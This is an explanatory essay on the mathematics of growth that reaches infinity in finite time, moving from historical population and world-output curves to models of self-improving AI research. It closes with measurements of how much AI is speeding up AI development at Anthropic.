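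The larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia came next, with hunter-gatherers who used boomerangs and spear-throwers, and then Tasmania, whose hunter-gatherers had neither. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the chance of this order would have been 1 in 120.

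Comparing these regions over the same period gives better evidence for the mechanism than the correlation over time does. But there are only five regions, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicted far too few people in the Americas relative to the Old World. The comparison supports the idea that population helped technology, but it can't show that growth follows a hyperbola.

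### The same curve for the world economy

Population growth slowed, but the world economy kept growing fast enough to raise the question again. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He fitted a model to estimates of it for 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars.

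The fitted effect of size was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times as large grows roughly three and a half times as fast. The effect is weaker than in the population formula, where ten times as many people grow about ten times as fast, but any effect above zero produces an infinity if nothing else intervenes.

Roodman had hoped the random shocks would make infinity possible but not inevitable. Instead, nearly every path starting from 2019 reached it, with 2047 as the median year. In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he gave a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the fitted model, the chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

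The world economy can't produce an infinite amount of anything, so this figure can't be the chance that the world avoids such an outcome. The calculation assumes that the equation will remain correct forever. Roodman pointed out that his range covers random events and errors in the constants, but not the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Similarly, the error bars in 1960 allowed for the date moving by a few years, but not for people starting to have fewer children.

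The output model already shows signs of diverging from the data. Roodman refitted it to earlier parts of the series and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded 90% of the simulated results, which suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. This may be a temporary slowdown, but the population curve began to fail in the same way: growth fell short while the long-run fit still looked excellent.

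### How good are the ancient figures?

World population figures for dates before 200 BC are estimates based on archaeology and anthropology. Most of the long series depend on one source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Other population series provide less confirmation than they seem to. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that the economist Angus Maddison's widely used figures draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Brad De Long, who built a series for world output, warned in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement between population estimates doesn't make them correct.

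The output figures aren't independent of the population figures either. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long filled a gap in his series using a relation between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. An equation that fits the output figures well for most of history is therefore largely fitting the population figures again.

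Kremer had a good answer to part of this objection. Random errors should make his pattern harder to find. If historians have underestimated the population in one century, growth over the next century will look too fast, so a small population will seem to have grown quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. He also argued that ancient growth was so slow that even large errors hardly matter. The estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC. Even if the real numbers were 2 million and 10 million, growth would still have been only about 0.03% a year.

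We can therefore be confident that the population grew much faster in recent centuries than in the Stone Age. We are less certain about the shape of the curve, which determines any date for infinity. The same few data points could come from smooth acceleration or from long stagnation with occasional jumps.

### After the singularity

The number of people can't be infinite, so the 1960 formula was certain to stop working before its singularity. But nobody could use it to work out how much earlier it would fail, or what would happen instead. Famine, epidemics, government limits on births or a voluntary move to smaller families would each have kept the population finite, and nobody could predict from the 24 estimates up to 1958 which of them would happen.

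Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the forecast had been getting more precise. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they could predict it to within about 10. This shows that the data had followed the curve for a long time, but it didn't rule out a later change in how people lived. The growth rate peaked 58 years before the predicted singularity, so the date was a very loose upper limit on how long the formula would last.

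The formula gives no real number for any time after its singularity, but demographers still forecast beyond that date. According to Sada El-Balad, the United Nations projects 8.9 billion people in 2035 and 9.7 billion in 2050. These projections could be wrong, but they come from a different model, based on births and deaths, that has no singularity. The old formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, but nobody concludes from this that human origins are unknowable.

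The 2047 date for the world economy has the same limits. Roodman treats it as a sign that the economy may be unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. When he added natural resources to a simulation, the economy took off, used up the resources and crashed. He considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. Falling birth rates broke the link between a richer economy and more researchers. Machines that do research could restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them even if people had fewer children. Whether that would restart the acceleration depends on how much the extra machines add to research, which can't be estimated from the history of human population.

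## When a self-improving loop reaches infinity

Machines that do research could speed up their own improvement without waiting for more people to be born. Suppose that computers take over the work of making computers faster, and that their first doubling of speed takes two years. They now work twice as fast, so if the next doubling needs the same amount of work, it takes one year. If this pattern continues, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time gets closer and closer to four years but never exceeds it, so the computers would become infinitely fast four years after the start.

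The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out a loop of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the simplified version above. When Solomonoff wrote, the price of computing was halving about every four years. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match all the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Adding them would double the number of researchers, and the price would then halve every two years.

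In his equations, each year's budget buys more artificial researchers at the current price, and the price falls at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. That number reaches infinity after about four and a half years if the budget is $100 million a year, 11 years if it is $10 million, and 21 and a half years if it is $1 million. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the time to infinity less than five times as long.

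Solomonoff didn't expect growth to reach infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. His equations leave out the growing difficulty that Hanson later pointed to. In the simplified loop, if each doubling needs 50% more work than the last, growth reaches infinity after eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential.

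### The growth equation

Recent models often describe such a loop with one equation. If A is a measure of the machines' ability,

rate of change of A = k × Aᵖ

where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. When p is 2, doubling A makes improvement four times as fast, as in the loop that takes 2 years, then 1, then half a year. The population formula of 1960 also has a p of about 2, and Roodman's fit to world output has a p of about 1.55.

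To find the date of infinity, we add up the time that each small gain takes. At ability A, a gain of dA takes dA/(kAᵖ). If p is 1 or less, the sum of these times from the starting level A₀ upwards has no limit. If p is above 1, the later gains go by so quickly that the total is finite:

time to infinity = 1 / (g × (p − 1))

Here g is the initial growth rate, k × A₀ᵖ⁻¹. A quantity that starts out growing at a rate of one doubling a year has a g of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

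| Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Years to infinity, starting at a rate of one doubling a year | Years to infinity, if the first doubling takes exactly a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.3% | 144 | 145 |
| 1.1 | 93.3% | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 70.7% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The last two columns differ because growth speeds up during the first year, so a quantity that starts growing at a rate of one doubling a year doubles in less than a year. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this causes confusion. With a p of 1.39 and a "doubling time" of 4.5 months, the quantity reaches infinity after 16.65 months if the doubling time describes the initial growth rate, or after 19 months if it is the time the first doubling actually takes.

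The value of p matters much more. With an estimate of 1.1, give or take 0.05, the loop could reach infinity in anywhere from just under 10 years to almost 29. If the error could be 0.1, the loop might never reach it.

Suppose we are sure that p lies between 1 and 2 and consider every value in that range equally likely. For a quantity that starts at a rate of one doubling a year, the median time to infinity is then 2.9 years. There is a one in ten chance that it takes more than 14.4 years and a one in a hundred chance that it takes more than 144. The average time is infinite, even though we are sure a singularity is coming, because values of p very close to 1 give such distant dates. Li and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever the probability density for p stays above zero as p falls to 1.

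### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The growth equation reaches infinity in finite time for every p above 1, so a double exponential needs a different equation. Moravec found one, after first getting infinities he hadn't expected.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that computers produce the world's knowledge and that each addition to it multiplies their speed. Speed then reaches infinity in a finite time. He considered this assumption too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if it rises with the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, it again reaches infinity in a finite time, which he had not expected from any of the weaker versions.

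Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) multiplied the rate of exponential growth by a logarithm and got the double exponential that Sandberg later reviewed.

Ord gives a general test for whether growth reaches infinity. Suppose A grows at a rate f(A), where f is any function that is always positive. A small gain dA then takes time dA/f(A). If these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite sum, there is a singularity. Otherwise, A keeps growing forever without reaching infinity at any date.

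Growth at the rate A log A keeps accelerating but still fails this test. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the fourth 0.22. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to have a limit. The first ten thousand doublings take about 9.2 units and the first million take about 13.8. If we square the logarithm, the first four doublings take 0.72, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.07 units, and infinitely many doublings take a total of only 1.44 units.

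A very small change in the growth rate can determine whether growth stays finite or reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec also multiplied his rate by the logarithm of the logarithm and got a triple exponential, which is still finite at every point in time. Multiplying by one more nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1, even 1.001, produces a singularity.

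The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in a coming technological singularity, preferred A log A growth. According to Ord, who made the same suggestion before coming across Kurzweil's, Kurzweil argued in 2003 that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. He also thought that double exponential growth was already visible in the historical record.

A log A could arise simply if A is the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, since researchers also duplicate one another's work and use up the easy ideas. Even a slight effect of that kind could push growth back below exponential. Ord writes that this kind of growth would be an interesting footnote if he had stopped there.

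### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately helps produce the next, but AI systems improve in rounds. A better training method contributes nothing to further research until someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord argues that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether the loop can reach infinity.

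He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own signal from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. An engineer can usually ignore steps that short and treat the rise as smooth. With AI, a round of self-improvement can take months or years, and treating the rise as smooth can change the answer completely.

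Suppose ability, A, starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after six months. Now suppose the machines improve in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A. Ability is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and 3,263,442 after four. This growth is extremely fast, but each year's figure is finite. A larger finite gain per round wouldn't change this, because by any given date the machines have completed only a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

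In this example, the doubling time falls steeply even though the generation time stays at one year. Ability rises sevenfold in the second year, 43-fold in the third and 1,807-fold in the fourth, so the average doubling time drops from 4.3 months to 2.2 and then to 1.1. A falling doubling time therefore indicates that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is heading for infinity.

Ord proves that a loop of separate rounds reaches infinity if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the times the rounds take must add up to a finite total, because otherwise the machines complete only finitely many rounds before any date. Second, ability must eventually pass every finite level if the rounds continue forever, rather than staying below some fixed level.

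Solomonoff's loop meets both conditions in its simplified form, because 2 + 1 + ½ and so on adds up to four years while speed keeps doubling. Moravec refined this, as Ord describes it, by asking how quickly the machines need to speed up. Suppose the first round takes a year. If the machines in round n are n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, and the total grows without limit. If they are n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, and the total is only 1.64 years. Speed can therefore reach infinity in a finite time with slower growth than Moore's law, since it doesn't have to double each round, but the rounds do have to keep shrinking towards zero.

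A loop that reaches infinity can, for a very long time, grow far more slowly than one that never does. Ord gives two examples. In the first loop, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds just 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 in both, then after four rounds, which take a little over two years, it is a number with 620 digits in the first loop and about 3 in the second. The second loop needs a million rounds and 13.5 years to reach 15. Yet A becomes infinite in the second loop after about 101 years and never does in the first.

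The theorem is correct, but it isn't a guide to how worried or hopeful we should be. Ord says that ruling out a literal infinity doesn't make self-improving AI safe. If all machines did was speed up research tenfold, the shape of the curve would stay the same, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Li and colleagues, who cite him, reach a similar result with a different model. They assume it takes a fixed time to put a discovery into use, so today's AI researchers have only the abilities of, say, three months ago. Any such delay replaces the singularity with double exponential growth, however large p is. With a three-month delay and a p of 1.39, the number of digits in A would double about every 6.4 months.

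Their proof assumes that all the AI labour is subject to the delay, so it doesn't cover a company that also has a second, faster way of improving its systems. This makes the theorem difficult to apply to AI developers, who have many loops at once. Ord mentions some that take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips; some that take months, such as designing a better training process; and some that take seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools that surround a model. He argues that the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon stall if everything else stayed the same. That seems likely, but it is an engineering judgement that the mathematics doesn't establish.

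### When the rounds stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero, so he expects them to reach a floor. Growth would then become linear if each generation adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each adds a fixed percentage, which he finds plausible. The exponential growth would have a much higher rate than when people did the research.

He sketches a possible explosion on this basis. While people do all the work, ability grows exponentially. As machines take over more of the research, the rounds get shorter, so ability grows faster than exponentially. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability nears a ceiling and levels off.

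In Solomonoff's loop, most of the improvement could come after the doubling time stops shrinking. Suppose the doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling also takes three months because none can be shorter. Growth is then faster than exponential only until the fourth doubling. At the end of year four, when the computers would have become infinitely fast without this limit, they are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast after five years and, if they haven't reached a ceiling, more than 500 million times as fast after ten.

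Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and would lose some games from a bad enough starting position. But an intelligence explosion might stop far short of perfect reasoning. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may use its chips poorly. The machines may also be unable to collect the data needed to learn some skills. Ord complains that people often assume an explosion would end near perfect rationality. If explosions can stop early, two of them might also end at quite different levels of ability.

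He gives no figures for the floor or the ceiling, so his phases describe how an explosion might go but don't forecast one. The fast exponential phase also assumes that each round adds the same percentage, which neither Good's argument nor knowing the generation time establishes.

### Infinity on one scale, 100% on another

A measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it fails on one task in 10. After five months it fails on one in 20, after nine months on one in 100, and after ten months it doesn't fail at all. The average number of tasks per failure after t months is 100/(10 − t), which is a hyperbola with a p of 2 and reaches infinity at ten months. But in the last month the system only improved from 99% to 100%, the same one-point gain as in every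 other month.

Ord gives essentially this example, using the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. He calls such an infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that goes away if one measures the same thing differently. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates.

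One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Ord warns that this resembles a mean time between failures. If it went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in METR's collection, but it might still be slow to learn new things or lack originality, and another system might be able to do much harder tasks. He also doubts that longer time horizons could drive an explosion, because completing longer tasks doesn't make the rounds of self-improvement shorter.

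Many disagreements about whether progress is accelerating are about which scale to use. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, on which a player with twice an opponent's strength has odds of two to one against them. Chess programs have improved exponentially on that measure, and both descriptions are correct.

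Taking a logarithm can turn growth that is faster than exponential into growth that isn't, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The value of p, however, depends on the scale used. If ability grows with a p of 2, its square grows with a p of 1.5. The date of infinity stays the same only because the initial growth rate doubles, so p and the growth rate should be measured on the same scale.

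Many recent models avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing produces. But as Ord notes, these are models of a labour explosion, in which there are ever more artificial researchers of the same kind. Even unlimited numbers of them might be poor at tasks where good work can't be automatically told from bad, since much recent progress in AI has relied on training with answers that a computer can check.

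### What early data can show

The table shows an exponential, a double exponential and a hyperbola that start at the same value with the same growth rate. Only the hyperbola has a singularity, at t = 1.

| t | Exponential, eᵗ | Double exponential, exp(eᵗ − 1) | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − t) | Hyperbola compared with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.111 | 0.5% higher |
| 0.3 | 1.350 | 1.419 | 1.429 | 6% higher |
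| 0.5 | 1.649 | 1.913 | 2.000 | 21% higher |
| 0.7 | 2.014 | 2.756 | 3.333 | 66% higher |
| 0.9 | 2.460 | 4.304 | 10.000 | 4 times as high |
| 0.99 | 2.691 | 5.426 | 100.000 | 37 times as high |

Almost a third of the way to the singularity, the hyperbola is only 6% above the exponential, and at the halfway point it is 21% above. A forecaster would find the two kinds of growth harder to tell apart than these gaps suggest, because they wouldn't know in advance which exponential to compare with. If they chose the growth rate to fit the data, they would find an exponential that stays within about 6% of the hyperbola all the way to t = 0.5. That is less than the error of the 1960 population formula, which was typically off by 7% on its own data.

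The hyperbola is even harder to tell from the double exponential. They differ by less than 1% at t = 0.3 and by less than 5% at t = 0.5.

Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless we assume a particular form for the equation, because his test depends on how growth behaves at ever higher levels of intelligence. Growth with a p of 1.5 today might slow down at ten times the present level, and growth with a p of 0.9 might speed up. He still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. But measurements of intelligence are rough, and when p is close to 1, a tiny difference determines whether the equation produces a singularity.

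In an example from Ord, ability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability grows roughly as exp(0.05t²), where t is in months. By this formula, ability would grow more than a thousandfold in the first year but would never reach a singularity.

Li and colleagues show that an observer who does know the form of the equation can do much better. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, each multiplies A by the same factor, and they arrive more often as A rises. The observer sees every improvement, knows how often they came at the start, and must decide whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating at one particular rate. Whichever is true, the observer may be wrong no more than 5% of the time.

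How soon an observer can decide depends on how large the improvements are. If p is 1.39 and growth starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, 130 improvements of 1% are enough. They take about 6.6 months, which leaves ten months on average before infinity. If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months, and fewer than two months remain. Larger improvements also make the date of the explosion less certain. In 90% of cases, it comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months with improvements of 1%, and after 9.7 to 31.9 months with doublings. With doublings, even an observer who knows all the constants can't narrow the range in percentage terms as the date approaches.

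These results don't contradict Ord's, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, their observer already knows what a real observer is trying to find out. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every possible case, since a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like none. Real observers also see only new models, published papers and test scores, not each improvement as it happens, and nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement in the sense the model requires.

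Ord recommends measuring the generation time directly, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main stages of training. These measurements wouldn't show how much each round adds, but a company can know that it takes four months to train a model, and have a good idea of which steps it could shorten, without guessing the shape of a curve from its first few points.

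## AI systems that do AI research

How far a self-improving loop goes also depends on how much each round adds. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that can help estimate this. Applying it to AI systems that do AI research leads directly to the growth exponent p.

### The production of ideas

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers:

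rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only 52% more, and ten times as many produce about four times as much. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same number of researchers.

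A fixed number of researchers can't even keep growth exponential, because each advance slows the next one. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to a growing population, which keeps supplying more researchers. If the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by λ/β percent a year.

With AI, better software can supply more researchers. Ord describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) adapted the equation to AI systems that can do research as well as people can. They let A stand for the efficiency of the software, so that computers with total power C do an amount of research labour equal to C × A. Replacing L with C × A gives

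rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. A gain in efficiency adds research labour, which speeds up progress (λ), but also uses up easy ideas, which slows it (β). The loop speeds itself up if λ is larger than β.

The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when p is.

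Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7%. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75 and p is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. The table shows how many years the software takes to reach various levels of efficiency, if the first doubling takes one year.

| Efficiency compared with the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
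|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times | 4.4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| About 1,000 times | 7.5 | 10 | 20 |
| About 1 million times | 11.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

The loop with an r of 0.75 fades, but it still makes the software a thousand times as efficient in 20 years. If the company also keeps buying computers, so that its computing power doubles every year, efficiency settles at three doublings a year. If better software didn't speed up research, the same growth in computing would produce only three-quarters of a doubling a year. An r below 1 rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but progress could still be several times faster than without the loop.

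Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably include some of that work too. The model assumes that the systems can already do the whole job of an AI researcher. If they can't, its equation overstates how much labour they supply.

### Measuring r

To estimate r, researchers need a field where they can measure both the research effort and the improvement it produced. In the chip figures that Thorstad used, transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was about 5. This didn't set off an explosion, because more transistors didn't bring a proportional increase in chip research.

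AI software is harder to measure. A new training method may halve the computing power needed for one task and do nothing for another, so the efficiency gain depends on the choice of tasks. Research effort, computing power and efficiency have also all grown together for years, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the researchers and how much from the larger computers they used for experiments. Published estimates vary across different kinds of software, with some above 1 and others below.

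Even a precise estimate of r wouldn't be enough to calculate how quickly the loop accelerates. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.2 but lowers p to 1.05, which doubles the time to infinity from the same initial growth rate. r could also change, and would probably fall as software approached the best possible efficiency.

### Computing power for experiments

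The equation treats research as labour alone, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a laboratory can run only a fixed number of experiments, adding researchers may achieve little.

Holding the number of experiments fixed can lower r considerably. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. Doubling labour without adding experiments raises the input by only 41%, which has the same effect as cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loop fades instead of accelerating.

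The main reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new training method needs half the computing, the same machines can run twice as many training experiments. Labour and experiments then both double when efficiency doubles, and r goes back to 1.2.

Whether better software lets researchers run more experiments therefore depends on how large those experiments must be. If researchers can test most ideas on small models of a fixed size, they can run more tests as the software improves. But if they can test an idea only in a training run that uses most of their company's computers, they will always be limited to a few tests, however efficient the software becomes.

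Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ones, finding bugs before starting and stopping failed runs early. This would help most if a large share of today's experiments are badly chosen, but it can't eliminate the need for experiments.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its R&D Automation Index to grade its AI research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area measured.

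These percentages don't translate directly into speed. If the 26% were a share of the researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly but didn't help with the rest, the research would go at most 35% faster. Anthropic also acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate work that AI has done.

AI systems are also improving rapidly on tests of research skill. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 they could reproduce about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a collection of published papers with their code and data. Fifteen months later they had nearly mastered it. But reproducing a result with the original code is much easier than deciding what to study next.

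The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's programmers produced eight times as much code on average in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding agents arrived. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa worked out what eight times as much code might mean for a researcher's total output. That depends on how well extra code can substitute for the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on code as coding gets faster, so AI would have to make coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code.

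Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding. If coding becomes 23 times as fast and code is a poor substitute for her other work, it makes sense for her to cut coding to about 17% of her time. She then produces eight times as much code and has two-thirds more time for everything else. In the standard economic model, her total output rises about 2.7-fold. If code is a better substitute, she might keep spending half her time coding, at eight times the speed, and her output would rise about 2.8-fold. These similar results support Kwa's conclusion that coding agents alone plausibly more than doubled what a researcher could do.

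The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI leads people to write long programs where short ones would do, or to write code for experiments that aren't worth running, the gain is smaller than calculated.

Staff surveys give even higher figures. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees answered a survey about Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, and their median estimate was a fourfold increase in their output. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people had spent on their answers.

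People often misjudge how AI affects the time their tasks take. In a study from early 2025, METR (2026) found that participants overestimated this effect by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models and concluded that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

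By October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

If AI really had multiplied all research labour by 12, progress would be about 4.4 times as fast with a λ of 0.6. The measured speed-up is much smaller. Staff may have overestimated the increase in labour, or AI may help most with work that wasn't holding up progress. λ may also be below 0.3, in which case adding labour achieves far less than the examples above assume.

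### METR's measurement

Researchers from METR were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

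METR had far better evidence than outsiders normally get. Anthropic showed it test scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and the computing used for training, and records of staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

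The main measurement uses AECI, which combines scores from many tests into one number. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate compares the slopes of two lines on a graph, so it depends on how the lines are drawn. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

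If the earlier growth rate is too low, the acceleration is overstated. If Anthropic was really gaining points a little over a third faster before October 2025, the acceleration would be 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR also lists reasons to think that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because METR had data on newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express adds that three of these models finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October.

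Those dates are relevant to Ord's point about generation time, but they don't measure it. Training runs can overlap, so a company could finish one every month or two even if each depended on discoveries from a year earlier.

### What caused the speed-up

A company can improve its models by training them on more computers, so METR first considered computing power. The computing power used for training has been growing for years, which can explain why models keep improving. But that growth would have had to speed up to explain why they now improve faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for many areas of training and was confident that computing power wasn't the cause of the faster improvement.

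That answers one of the doubts Todd raised in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought that Mythos might be a sign of acceleration, but that it was only one data point and that its strength might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR had data on more models over a longer period.

METR hadn't expected a clear acceleration, because research gets harder and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power. A large speed-up would probably need a large increase in something else, most obviously the research labour that AI supplied.

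METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and guessed the share at about 80%, but it stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling due to AI. METR considered the surveys very weak evidence, however, because people answered them quickly and a gain in one person's productivity needn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

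On the simplest reading, 80% of a 90% speed-up means that progress was about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. With a λ of 0.6, this would require about 2.5 times as much research labour. That is much less than the 12-fold gain in the October survey and close to the 2.7 or 2.8 from Kwa's coding calculation. The agreement with Kwa's figures is encouraging but far from conclusive, since the value of λ is only an example and the 80% is a guess.

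Staff told METR that AI was helping mostly as an assistant. Fully autonomous research contributed less, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people still doing part of the work, and it falls well short of the machine Good described, which designs its own successor.

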